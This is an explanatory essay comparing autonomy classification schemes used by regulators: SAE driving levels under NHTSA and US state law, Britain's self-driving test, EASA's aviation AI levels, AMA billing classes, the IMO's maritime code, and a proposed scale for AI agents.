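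California's case against Tesla concerned ordinary words rather than a false claim about levels. In 2022 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It ruled against Tesla in December 2025 and threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days. In February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licence, because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there. The levels are a convenient way to explain what was wrong with the names, but the complaint makes sense without them, because the names suggested that the car could drive itself when the driver had to supervise it.

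In April 2025, China's industry ministry also told carmakers not to exaggerate what their driving assistance could do, and Reuters reported that they were to drop terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" from their advertisements. A regulator can enforce a list of forbidden words without anyone having to learn a scale. But marketing departments can invent new words, while a defined level would still apply to a product whatever it was called. Levels are therefore probably more useful to advertising regulators than to the people who read the advertisements.

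### Fewer and plainer categories

Defenders of J3016 can fairly reply that SAE wrote it for engineers. Kim and colleagues agree that it was meant for experts and that the trouble comes from its wider use. Koopman (2021), a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the same point in a guide for the public, which PAVE also publishes. He wants engineers to keep the levels and the public to have separate categories based on what the person in the car has to do.

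BASt, the German institute whose early levels SAE largely adopted, now uses just three modes to explain driving automation to the public. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, describe them as follows.

| Mode | Driving levels | Role of the person | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | 1 and 2 | Driver | Watch the road constantly and correct the system when necessary |
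| Automated | 3 | User | Stay available and take over when the system asks |
| Autonomous | 4 and 5 | Passenger | Nothing, and may sleep |

BASt has three modes, and people in the Munich studies also used three categories, but the boundaries differed in the card-sorting study. Participants in that study grouped assisted and automated driving together, whereas BASt separates them because a driver who treats an assisted car as an automated one may crash. People therefore still have to learn BASt's modes, although these are easier to learn than six levels.

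To test how well people do with some help, Czupi and Shi recruited 37 BASt employees from outside its automotive division. All of them read the institute's explanation of the three modes, then watched videos of dashboard displays for seven systems. For one group, the systems had descriptive names such as "Assisted Mode", and most displays added a reminder such as "Please supervise and correct". The other group saw names in the style of real products, such as "Premium Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot", without reminders.

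The group with descriptive names and reminders identified their role correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the group with brand names. Six of the 19 people in the first group could put the system names in order of automation, but none of the 18 in the second could. The experiment does not show whether the names or the reminders made the difference, and the participants worked for the institute that devised the modes, so they were probably receptive to them. But the group with brand names had read about the same three modes only minutes earlier and still got half the answers wrong. A simple public scale seems to need a display in the car that shows which mode is on. Czupi and Shi cite design guidelines that advise against showing drivers technical terms such as SAE levels at all.

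Seppelt and colleagues would cut the scale to two words, "driving" and "riding". George Nicols of Toyota suspects that many people already think either the car drives or they do, and the two words would suit them. But Seppelt's survey did not test the words, and they fit Level 3 badly. People in a Level 3 car are riding until the car signals them to take over, and they may then have only seconds to start driving, but a passenger who had learned only "riding" might be asleep.

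Labels for hands and eyes avoid this problem by giving the driver an instruction. Hitachi Astemo's engineers use "feet off", "hands off", "eyes off" and "mind off". Super Cruise is hands off but eyes on, while the version of Autopilot in Teoh's survey was hands on and eyes on. Both are Level 2, but the labels show whether the driver must keep their hands on the wheel, which the level doesn't specify. The labels also distinguish "eyes off" from "mind off", which is roughly the difference between Levels 3 and 4.

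All these proposals give the driver less to learn than J3016 does. None would have drivers read separate ratings for steering, supervision, fallback and weather. Kim and colleagues want a richer classification for experts that separates system capabilities, operational design domain and human responsibilities. For the public, they suggest grouping those details into a few modes, such as manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. They compare this to biology, where most people need only the genus of small cats but specialists want the species.

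The public's trouble with six levels therefore supports a shorter scale, but it gives no reason to think that drivers would cope better with a profile. Even a shorter scale would not correct some dangerous mistakes. A driver can know that she has to supervise the car and still wrongly believe that it will brake for a deer. Correcting that belief requires telling her what this particular system cannot do.

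## What does a law gain by drawing its line at a level?

A driver can learn from a car's manual and dashboard what that particular car cannot do. A legislature has more use for broad categories because it writes a single text to cover all manufacturers, including some that do not exist yet. American regulators have used the driving levels as bright lines for several years, so that companies know in advance which duties apply. British law reformers wanted the same certainty but decided not to base it on the levels.

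### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, because the legislature sets the number before anyone drives. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because nobody knows exactly what it requires until a court decides whether 40 was reasonable on a particular road and night. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. A rule usually costs more to write, since its drafters have to investigate in advance, while a standard costs more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for courts judging what they did.

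This comparison gives a break-even point. Let D be the extra cost of drafting the rule, and let S be the amount the rule saves in each case. S has to take in the cost of wrong decisions as well as the time of officials and lawyers. After N cases the rule has saved N × S, so it is the cheaper choice once

N > D / S.

If S is zero or negative, the rule never earns back its extra drafting cost.

Suppose a state wants to require permits for some driving systems. It could require one for every system at Level 3 or above, which is a rule, or for every system that is "unusually hazardous", which is a standard.

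| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Applying it to one product | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| Share of products classified wrongly | 10% | 4% |
| Average cost of errors per product, at $100,000 an error | $10,000 | $4,000 |

The rule costs $1.8 million more to draft than the standard. Including the cost of errors, each product costs $15,000 under the rule and $44,000 under the standard, so the rule saves $29,000 per product and becomes cheaper overall at the 63rd product. This result depends heavily on the cost of a wrong decision. If that cost is $1 million, perhaps because the decision lets a dangerous car onto the road, each product costs $105,000 under the rule and $80,000 under the standard. The standard is then cheaper for any number of products.

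A legislature that cites J3016 instead of inventing its own threshold avoids much of the drafting, because SAE has already done it. If borrowing SAE's definitions cuts the cost of writing the rule to $300,000, and an error still costs $100,000, the rule pays for itself at the fourth product. A small state might never have to classify 63 driving systems, so this saving could decide whether the rule is worth writing.

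Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to do what a law requires when they can find out cheaply what that is. Carmakers commit to a design long before anyone drives the car. They can design to a threshold that has already been published, but a court's opinion of what counts as "unusually hazardous" comes too late to change the design.

The economic argument supports bright lines, but it does not yet favour a single digit, because a regulator can draw a bright line with several properties as well as with one. Kaplow distinguished when officials settle a law's content from how detailed the law is, and set out the distinction again twenty years later in *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012). A rule can be as detailed as its drafters like. For example, a permit rule could cover Level 3 systems only above 40 miles an hour, and Level 4 systems only if they carry passengers.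 It would take more work to write and learn, but it would still be a rule.

### Which crashes a company must report

NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, uses the levels to decide which crashes companies must report to it. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect in June 2025 and binds the manufacturers and operators on its list. It applies to crashes on public roads in which the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. An attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement, even if the car rejected it.

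The definitions set the threshold at Level 3, since an automated driving system is "a Level 3, Level 4, or a Level 5 system". NHTSA calls its definition of each level "coterminous" with SAE's in the April 2021 edition of J3016, which in effect adopts SAE's wording. The duties then differ as follows.

| Most serious result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag opening, or a collision involving a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
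| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage over $1,000, or less in some collisions | No report | Report the following month |

The order does not cover cars at Levels 0 and 1. A company that fails to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, so it has good reason to know which level its cars are.

Suppose a car scrapes a parked van. Nobody needs a hospital and no airbag opens, but the car has to be towed. The company must report the crash within five days if a Level 3 system was driving, but doesn't have to report it at all if a Level 2 system was steering.

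The difference makes some sense, since a driver at Level 2 was supposed to be watching and should have prevented the crash. But the driver may have trusted the car to avoid the van, as the people Singer and Jenness trained on "AutonoDrive" were inclined to do. In that case the two crashes have much the same cause, yet the rule treats them differently. The order as first issued (NHTSA, 2021) required companies to report tow-aways at Level 2 as well. The agency says its latest changes remove unnecessary burdens while keeping the safety benefits. As a side effect, nobody can fairly compare the total number of reported crashes at Level 2 with the total at Levels 3 to 5, because companies must report scrapes at Levels 3 to 5 that they don't have to report at Level 2.

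Every line treats some similar cases differently, so it matters how much harm a misplaced case does. NHTSA has kept that harm fairly small. Companies must report the worst crashes on both sides of the line, and the agency can also open a defect investigation based on any other information it has, since the same federal safety statute covers both driver assistance and automated driving systems. The rule in the invented example was also worthwhile because its errors did little harm. A law that banned Level 3 cars, or let them onto the road without inspection, would have to be much more accurate.

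The line is harder to apply than it looks on paper. According to NHTSA, companies reporting under earlier versions of the order classified some Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and some automated driving systems as Level 2. The agency has been working with them to correct the data. These companies build or operate such vehicles and had SAE's definitions to consult. Some of the confusion that surveys found among car owners evidently extends to the people who fill in official forms, so a regulator should count the work of checking classifications as part of the rule's burden.

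Under the order, whether a company must report a crash depends on the level, the severity of the crash and whether the system was engaged. A company can establish each of these without arguing about what is reasonable, so the order is a rule in Kaplow's sense.

### A technical document in a statute

States have used the same line for other purposes. Nevada's statute defines an autonomous vehicle as one with a driving system designed to function at Level 3, 4 or 5 under J3016. California's 2018 testing regulations cover vehicles capable of operating at those three levels. Under them, a company needed a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to test a Level 3 car but not a Level 2 car.

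SAE describes the scale in J3016 as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative" and "technical rather than legal". In a joint report of January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, quoted both phrases and declined to tie British law to the levels.

This objection to using the levels in law is weaker than it sounds, because legislatures routinely give legal force to technical descriptions. A weight limit for lorries relies on the definition of a kilogram, but the legislature decides how many kilograms to allow. NHTSA likewise took its description of Level 2 from SAE and added the duty to report itself.

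Keeping the law consistent with the standard is harder. NHTSA's order names the April 2021 edition of J3016, so a new edition will not change anyone's duties until the agency amends the order. But engineers and lawyers could one day mean different things by "Level 3", which would undo some of the benefit of a shared vocabulary. A legislature could avoid this by referring to whichever edition is current, but that would let a private standards body rewrite part of the law. So far the problem has been small, because SAE has kept the numbers and their basic meaning through four editions.

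A bigger problem is that manufacturers assign their own levels, based on what they intended to build. That is acceptable when an engineer is describing her own product, but a regulator has to decide whether to believe the level she claims.

### Claiming a lower level

Suppose a company has built a system that could do all the driving on most roads. The company can tell drivers to supervise it at all times and call it Level 2. A critic would have little ground under J3016 for calling this false, because the level depends on the role the manufacturer designed for the driver. The company then has fewer crashes to report to NHTSA and, under rules like California's, may be able to argue that it needs no permit. If the car hits something, the company can point out that the driver should have been watching.

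In 2020 Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that its feature for steering through city streets was a Level 2 system. If that was right, the permit rules did not cover the feature, even though members of the public were trying it out on ordinary roads. The description may well have been accurate, since drivers did have to supervise the feature. A low level is not evidence of bad faith either. But the example shows that whether the permit rules apply can depend on a classification the company makes itself.

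NHTSA has closed one version of the loophole. Its order treats a prototype as an automated driving system if the company intends it to function as one "in its mature form", whether or not a safety operator is on board. A robotaxi company therefore cannot put an employee behind the wheel of its test cars, call them Level 2 and stop reporting minor crashes. But the classification still depends on the company's intention, so if a company says it will always want a supervising driver, its cars still count as Level 2.

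A company that claims a lower level has to accept its limits. It cannot honestly sell a Level 2 car as one in which the owner may read a book, or run a taxi service with nobody at the wheel. To offer either, it has to claim a higher level. Companies are most tempted to stay at Level 2 when a higher level would bring new duties but little that they could sell, or when they can describe the car as Level 2 to regulators and give it a more exciting name for buyers. California's action against Tesla targeted names of that kind, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability".

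Makers of AI agents could move down a level more easily than carmakers could. Suppose a law required a licence for agents at L5 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, where the user only watches. A developer could add a single approval click, call the user an approver, and release nearly the same agent at L4. Changing the driver's role changes what a carmaker can promise its customers, but many users of an office agent would hardly notice one extra click.

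A regulator can respond, as Britain has chosen to, by testing what the product does as well as asking what it is for, and by taking the decision away from the manufacturer.

### The British test

People consulted by the Law Commissions wanted a clear boundary between technology that helps a driver and technology that lets a vehicle drive itself without anyone monitoring it. The levels seemed to offer one at Level 3, but the consultations showed that interpretations of each level varied considerably, even among people working in the field. The Commissions noted that people tend to consult SAE's summary charts rather than the 41-page document behind them. A common mistake was to think that only a Level 5 vehicle could finish a trip without human help, when a Level 4 vehicle can do so if the whole trip lies within its operational design domain.

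The Commissions' main reason concerned intention. SAE set out to describe what designers were trying to build, while the Commissions needed a way for officials to verify that a system was good enough for the law to stop treating the person in the driving seat as the driver. The Commissions found Level 3 the hardest to deal with because a Level 3 system does all the driving but still relies on a person to step in.

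They proposed that a system should count as self-driving only if it is safe when nobody is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. The system may ask a person to take over if the signal is clear and leaves enough time, but it must not otherwise rely on that person to respond to events. This test does not match the boundary between any two SAE levels. SAE expects the user of a Level 3 system to respond to an evident vehicle failure as well as to a request from the system. A Level 3 system that relied on the user to notice a mechanical breakdown would presumably fail the British test, while one that always issued its own warning could pass.

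The Commissions kept much of SAE's vocabulary, including "dynamic driving task" and "operational design domain", but left out the level numbers. They also chose the term "self-driving", which SAE discourages. J3016 doesn't define that term, so they were free to give it a legal meaning.

Parliament enacted a test of this kind in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if its makers designed or adapted it to travel autonomously using one of its features, and if it is "capable of doing so, by means of that feature, safely and legally". It travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A vehicle is assessed for particular places and circumstances, so the same car can pass for motorways but fail for towns.

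The word "safely" brings back the uncertainty that a bright line is meant to remove. The Act defines it as travelling to "an acceptably safe standard", which the government must judge in the light of a published statement of principles. Those principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. In Kaplow's terms this is closer to a standard than a rule. But a minister applies it before the vehicle goes into use, and not a court after a crash. If the minister is satisfied, the vehicle receives an authorisation, which takes effect when it goes into a public register. The authorisation has to specify:

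- the feature that passed, and how a person turns it on and off
- whether the feature needs a "user-in-charge"
- the locations and circumstances in which it passed.

Officials make the difficult judgment once for each type of vehicle. After that, a driver, an insurer or a police officer only has to check whether the feature is in the register and whether it was on. The register still gives the law a bright line, but nobody needs to know the feature's level.

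A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not doing so while an authorised feature drives. For example, a woman is answering emails in a motorway traffic jam when her car drifts across a lane marking and clips a motorcycle. She has committed no offence arising from the way the car was driven, because she was not driving it. A few miles later the jam clears, and the car signals that she must take over. It must keep driving safely during the transition period and give a further alert when the period ends. If she is still typing then, she loses her immunity, though the car must be able to deal safely with her failure to respond. If it breaches that requirement and an offence results, she regains her immunity.

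She keeps a driver's other responsibilities throughout the journey, such as liability for where she leaves the car parked or for an unpaid toll. She also loses her immunity if she deliberately interferes with the equipment so that the feature works where it isn't authorised. If she relies on the immunity in court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time. SAE's levels describe who is supposed to do the driving, but they don't cover any of these matters.

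A vehicle with no user-in-charge belongs to a separate category. It will be a crime to use one on a public road without a licensed operator overseeing the journey, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the crime causes a death. Because the penalties are so severe, a legislature could hardly let the manufacturer decide how a vehicle is classified.

The British test deals better with companies that claim too much than with those that claim too little. A company that calls its car self-driving has to satisfy an official that the car can drive itself. But the test also requires that the vehicle be intended to travel autonomously, and a company that sells a highly capable system as driver assistance can say it had no such intention. Its customers then remain ordinary drivers with no immunity. Companies have a reason to seek authorisation because it lets them offer customers something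 valuable, the freedom to stop watching the road. They have less reason to seek it if buyers are content to supervise the car, or to pretend to.

Authorisation can also change as evidence comes in, whereas a Level 4 car stays at Level 4 even if it keeps running red lights. The government can suspend or withdraw authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, or if it stops passing the test in even one of the places or circumstances that the authorisation covers.

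How well any of this works is unknown. In a copy of the Act updated to 12 June 2026, the test, the authorisation scheme and the user-in-charge's immunity were not yet in force. Two narrower changes, about tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts, took effect in January 2026. The government also cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement of safety principles. NHTSA's order has already produced years of crash reports, though they include classification mistakes. Britain's scheme could be slow or expensive, since officials must examine each type of vehicle, whereas a company can quickly assign a level to its own system.

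### How many lines one law needs

NHTSA defines Levels 1 to 5 separately, but its order uses them to make only three groups. Companies have no duty under the order at Levels 0 and 1, a limited duty at Level 2 and a fuller one at Levels 3 to 5. The British scheme also has three groups, but it divides vehicles differently, into those with a driver, those with a user-in-charge and those with neither. NHTSA groups a robotaxi with a traffic-jam system that needs a person ready to take over, because the order is meant to collect crash reports. The British scheme separates the two because its purpose is to settle who is responsible.

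In 2019 the Law Commissions proposed to regulate driverless passenger services separately from other vehicles that could travel without a responsible person on board, such as those carrying freight. Many respondents thought the distinctions were overly complex and difficult to apply. The Commissions dropped them and recommended a single licensing scheme for every vehicle without a responsible person on board, with an additional permit for passenger services. Because people were responding to actual proposals, this is direct evidence that simplicity matters to those who have to work with a law. But it supports having few categories, which need not come from a ranked scale. Parliament still required every authorisation to list locations and circumstances alongside the category.

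A scale becomes more useful when there are many laws. Different legislatures, or one legislature with different aims, can pick their lines from the same list. Nevada starts its category of autonomous vehicles at Level 3 and a narrower one, "fully autonomous", at Level 4. A carmaker that knows its car's level can tell where the car falls under both, and under NHTSA's order as well. Because the levels have an order, a duty that begins at Level 3 also applies at Level 4 without being drafted again. Britain has given up some of this convenience. A company that sells the same car in Nevada and Scotland will have to classify it both by level and by the self-driving test. The Commissions themselves advised readers to learn SAE's levels to compare different countries' laws.

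That benefit comes from having a common list, and it grows as more laws use the list, but it doesn't mean that any one of those laws needs six levels. NHTSA's order doesn't distinguish among Levels 3, 4 and 5, so a company that moved its cars from Level 3 to Level 5 would have to report the same crashes.

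## Have levels worked for regulators outside road traffic?

Road regulators borrowed a scale that engineers had already agreed on, whereas the bodies in charge of aviation, medicine and shipping wrote their own. The European aviation agency has kept its levels but combines them with a second rating. The publishers of American medical billing codes have kept their classes after rewriting the definitions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, drew up four degrees of ship autonomy and then left them out of its rules.

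### Aviation: levels as an order of work

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sorts AI applications by how they share work with people. At Level 1, "assistance", the software adds to what a person can do. At Level 2, "teaming", it can make some decisions itself while working with a person. At Level 3, "advanced automation", the person using the system may be somewhere else or not present at all.

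EASA has also divided the levels. mefby, an unofficial guide to the agency's concept paper on AI, describes Level 2A as cooperation, in which the AI helps a person reach their own goal, and 2B as collaboration on a shared goal. At 3A a remote person can step in when the system raises an alert, and at 3B nobody is involved. This distinction is close to SAE's between driving Levels 3 and 4.

The autonomy level does not settle how much evidence a developer must produce that its system is safe. According to mefby, each AI system also gets an assurance level, which reflects how much damage a failure could do. Suppose one Level 1 tool tells a mechanic which panel to open first, and another advises a pilot where to land after an engine failure. A person makes the decision in both cases, but bad advice delays the mechanic by a few minutes and could lead to the loss of the pilot's aircraft. The assurance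 level captures this difference, which the autonomy level misses, as it did with the calculator agent.

EASA has used the levels mainly to decide what to write guidance about first. It started with the systems that leave most to people and is working upwards, which is a sensible use of an ordinal scale. AIN (2024), an aviation news service, reported that the second issue of EASA's concept paper refined the guidance for Level 1 and added guidance for Level 2. A draft third issue covers Level 3. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reports that the head of the agency's AI programme said its framework would allow it to certify a Level 1 system in 2025.

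The formal rules are following the same sequence. According to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), EASA published its first rulemaking proposal on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025. The proposal sets out detailed specifications in response to the EU AI Act and adapts the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that the proposal prepares the industry for requirements at Levels 1 and 2. It also reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this general framework to the rules of each aviation domain.

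EASA's 2020 roadmap, as summarised in DataScience.aero's *Certification of AI systems by 2025*, put fully autonomous systems at the third and highest level, with people involved only in design and supervision. EASA now calls that level "advanced automation", a more modest name, and allows for a person who watches from a distance.

Aviation is weak evidence for or against levels, because the 2025 text was a proposal open to comment. The scale has helped EASA organise its own work, but it has not yet been tested by years of company filings, as the driving levels have under NHTSA's order.

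### Medicine: three classes and a rewrite

American doctors report their services with Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes, a list of more than 11,000 codes published by the American Medical Association (AMA). Appendix S of the list sorts services that use AI into three classes: assistive, augmentative and autonomous. The AMA is a professional body, not a regulator, but its *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice* describes the codes as enabling payment to doctors.

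The class supplies wording for a code's description, and insurers can use it to match payment to what the software does, but Appendix S sets no prices. The class also does not determine whether a code belongs in Category I or Category III. Most AI services enter the list in Category III, which is temporary and allows the AMA to collect data on them. To reach Category I, a service needs peer-reviewed evidence that it is safe and effective, regardless of how autonomous it is.

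An insurer can tell from a service's class in the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) whether a doctor's reading is part of the service. *Appendix S* lists code 92229, for retinal imaging, as autonomous, which means that the software interprets the images and reaches a clinical conclusion without a doctor taking part at the time. It lists code 75580, for software that estimates how well blood flows through the arteries of the heart, as augmentative, so a doctor must interpret the result and write a report.

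In May 2026 the panel that edits the codes revised the definitions of all three classes.

| Class | Wording in 2025 | Wording since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analysing it; a doctor interprets | Provides relevant data without deriving a score, index or classification; a doctor interprets |
| Augmentative | Analyses or quantifies data; a doctor interprets | Derives a score, index or classification different in kind from the input; any interpretation by a doctor may belong to a separate service |
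| Autonomous | Interprets data and reaches conclusions alone | Derives such results, interprets them alone, and gives a definitive diagnosis or recommends or starts treatment |

The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* explains why the panel revised its AI taxonomy. After more than four years of applications, applicants and reviewers wanted clearer boundaries, especially between assistive and augmentative. Doctors also wanted to know when they had to interpret a result and when it could stand alone. The panel kept the three classes, formally defined the troublesome terms, and replaced "machine" with "software output(s)" throughout. It also made the autonomous class harder to enter, because under the old wording software could qualify by stating how likely a disease was.

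The autonomous class has three levels. For example, software might calculate a change in a patient's insulin dose. At Level I, the software recommends the change, but a doctor must accept it before it takes effect. This is an approval gate, a point at which a system must wait for a person's consent before it acts. At Level II, the software makes the change unless the doctor stops it, and must first give the doctor a reasonable chance to do so, for instance by sending an alert. At Level III, the software makes the change and keeps adjusting the dose unless a doctor intervenes.

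As the AMA gained experience with the scale, it revised Level III, the highest level, to require more work from doctors. The 2025 text stated only that a doctor would have to take the initiative to contest what the software did. AMA's *CPT Appendix S* now requires doctors to oversee the software and review its performance, typically over several interventions.

The new boundary between assistive and augmentative still looks hard to apply. Assistive software may use phrases such as "risk for", but a "risk score" makes software augmentative. Two programs could run the same calculation on a heart tracing, with one printing "at risk for weak heart function" and the other "risk score: 7". They would appear to belong in different classes, although a doctor would learn much the same thing from either.

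Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog on medical payment, argues that the classes are unstable because they combine several axes, and that even a three-question decision tree fails under the present definitions. The classes do combine several axes. Assistive and augmentative software differ in the kind of output they produce, while augmentative and autonomous software differ in who interprets it. Levels I to III depend on what happens if the doctor does nothing. But the blog accepts the idea of a short list. It proposes its own set of three classes, with neutral names and mutually exclusive rules that would be tested before publication.

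The AMA measures the taxonomy's success by the growth in codes that use it. The code list had one AI-classified code when the panel first saw the taxonomy in 2021, and the panel has since accepted 43, for code years up to 2028. Richard Frank, who co-chairs the committee that proposed the revision, credits the taxonomy with giving people the language to write the codes. Some of the growth must come from the number of AI products that companies want doctors to be able to bill for, as the AMA's announcement acknowledges. The panel's decision to redraw the taxonomy's boundaries instead of starting again is stronger evidence of success, because it came after four years of complaints from people who had to use them.

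### Shipping: four degrees and then none

The IMO's scale never carried a legal duty. *Autonomous shipping* explains that the IMO identified its degrees of autonomy for a "scoping exercise", in which it reviewed its treaties for provisions that would block autonomous ships or need amending.

| Degree | The ship |
|---|---|
| One | Some automated processes and decision support, with seafarers on board to operate it |
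| Two | Remotely controlled, with seafarers on board |
| Three | Remotely controlled, with no seafarers on board |
| Four | Fully autonomous |

The degrees suited that job because lawyers could check each provision against four kinds of ship. A rule that somebody must keep a lookout from the bridge, for example, causes no difficulty at degree one but a serious one at degree three. The degrees work less well as a scale of autonomy. Degrees two and three both cover remotely controlled ships and differ in whether anyone is on board. Degree four, the only one for autonomous ships, differs from degree three in who controls the ship.

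The IMO dropped the degrees of autonomy while drafting its rules. In a 2022 proposal to the IMO for a code on autonomous ships, Japan and Russia already listed revising the degrees "as necessary" among the tasks. In April 2023 a joint working group agreed that every such ship should have a human master, who would be responsible "regardless of mode of operation or degree or level of autonomy" (quoted in Faivre, 2026, *Updates on the developments of the IMO MASS Code*). The final text keeps the references to the master and the mode of operation but omits the degree and level of autonomy.

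That text is IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which the organisation adopted in May 2026 and invited governments to apply from 1 July. It is voluntary and covers cargo ships. It uses "modes of operation" instead of degrees, to record whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether people are on board. Each mode applies to a function, such as navigation or mooring, and can change during a voyage.

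Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, an article published by the industry body Shipping Australia, explains why a single degree does not fit a whole ship. One function can be autonomous while another is remotely operated and a third needs people on board, and the arrangement may change with traffic, weather or the rules of a port. The Code therefore requires a record, attached to the ship's safety certificate, that lists its functions for each phase of the voyage. An invented cargo ship might have entries like these:

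| Phase | Function | Who performs it | Who supervises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Navigation | Software on board | Remote operator ashore |
| Open sea | Engines | Remote operator ashore | Engineer on board |
| Port approach | Navigation | Officer on board | Master on board |
| Port approach | Engines | Engineer on board | Master on board |

At sea, the ship's navigation resembles degree four and its engines resemble degree two. Near port, all its systems resemble degree one. Calling it a degree four ship would worry a harbour master who only meets it with an officer steering. Calling it degree one would mislead a fishing boat captain who meets it in mid-ocean.

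The record must also state the weather, areas and traffic in which the ship may operate, what it does when it leaves those limits, and which ordinary shipping rules it departs from. Officials use this information to judge whether the ship is as safe as a conventional one. If the owner later changes the arrangement, the relevant part of the risk assessment must be repeated. The Code gives the example of a control centre whose staff are approved to run one ship and then take on a second. Neither ship's degree of autonomy would change, though each operator might have half as much attention to give each ship.

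Another reason the IMO could do without a scale is that the Code requires human oversight in every mode. Crew and remote operators must always be able and ready to take over from an autonomous function. In road law, Level 3 is useful because it marks the point where the driver may stop watching the road. A scale is less useful when the main legal requirement for people is the same at every level.

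Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, thinks this demand contradicts the Code's own definition of "autonomous", which refers to control without human intervention. Working from a late draft, she doubts that a completely autonomous function could exist under the Code. The demand and the definition can be reconciled, since software may steer for days without intervention while somebody stays ready to override it, much as a Level 3 car drives itself with a person ready to take over. But she is right that the Code hardly allows for a ship that needs no human at all.

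The replacement has drawbacks. The blank record takes up five pages, and some of those at the adopting session thought the draft form might need simplifying, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*. The committee has agreed to a period of gathering experience with the Code but ran out of time to plan it. It aims to adopt a mandatory version by 2030, to take effect in 2032, but several delegations called that unrealistic and suggested 2036. Nobody yet knows whether officials in different countries will fill in and read the records in the same way.

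People also still refer to the old scale. gCaptain, a shipping news site, reported that the Code "covers four degrees of autonomy", although the Code's definitions contain no such scale. Shahbakhsh concedes that the degrees are familiar, simple and easy to repeat, and a five-page form has none of these advantages.

### One service or a whole ship

The two scales that survived have both grown more detailed. EASA's three levels have become at least five steps, and the AMA's three classes become five if the levels inside the autonomous class are counted separately. EASA also considers the damage a failure could do, and the AMA considers the strength of the medical evidence, so neither body relies on its scale alone. NHTSA's crash-reporting order similarly combines the driving level with the severity of the crash.

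The size of the task also helps explain the different outcomes. A CPT code covers one service, such as producing a finding from retinal images, which is an even narrower task than driving. A cargo ship has to be navigated, powered, loaded, moored and protected from fire, with different people or software in charge of each. Aviation lies between the two. EASA's levels apply to single applications but have to cover very different kinds of work, and the agency has left the details of how they apply in each domain to later rules.

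The IMO's degrees described a whole ship, whereas SAE rates one driving feature at a time. Shipping is therefore better evidence against giving a large system one number than against using short categories. The new Code still uses a few plain labels ("autonomous", "remotely operated", and with or without people on board), but it applies them to one function in one phase of a voyage at a time.

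## Do the scales for AI agents give a shared vocabulary?

Companies that buy AI agents often have no short way to say how freely the software acts. Reavis (2026) proposes one in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*. He is chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance. He wants agents to have a shared vocabulary like J3016, which he calls the "lingua franca" of vehicle automation and says regulators, manufacturers, insurers and consumers all understand.

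Reavis complains that one company's "agent" drafts replies for a person to check, while another's changes live software or moves money without anyone approving each step. Whoever has to explain either one to a board, a regulator or an insurer must start from scratch. He estimates that most organisations using agents have no formal way to classify their autonomy and decide case by case how much to allow. This is an informed guess, based on conversations and on surveys he doesn't name.

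### Controls that rise with the level

Reavis's scale has six levels. At Level 0 the software only informs people, who take every action themselves. At Level 1 it can act, but a person must approve each action first. At Level 2 a person approves a whole plan, such as reorganising a body of code, and the agent then makes dozens of changes without asking again. At Level 3 the agent makes decisions within set boundaries. For example, it might approve expenses up to $1,000 and pass larger ones to a person. At Level 4 people approve nothing and only watch for odd behaviour, with a switch to stop the agent. At Level 5 the agent sets its own goals, which he thinks no company should allow today.

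He wants stricter controls at higher levels. The owner of a business unit could authorise a Level 1 agent, but a Level 3 agent might need a review board, and a Level 4 agent an executive who accepts the risk in writing. A company might review a Level 1 agent once a year and a Level 4 agent every week. He also insists that software must enforce the boundaries, because a policy that restricts an agent to test systems is worthless if the agent has the passwords to the live ones.

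A company can tie its controls to levels in this way on its own, because its review board can ignore how anyone else numbers agents. Talking to insurers and regulators is harder, because they and the company have to use the same scale.

Reavis overstates how well the driving levels work as a shared vocabulary, since car owners and even some companies in the industry get them wrong. But this weakens his case only a little, because he mainly wants to help security staff, boards and insurers, who can look up a definition.

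He also has doubts about his own proposal, which he calls an invitation to a conversation. He wonders whether three levels would do as well as six, and whether hospitals and banks need different scales. He doesn't know how anyone would audit a claimed level, or how the levels would fit laws such as the EU AI Act. He also isn't sure that an agent should have a single level, since it might deserve Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others.

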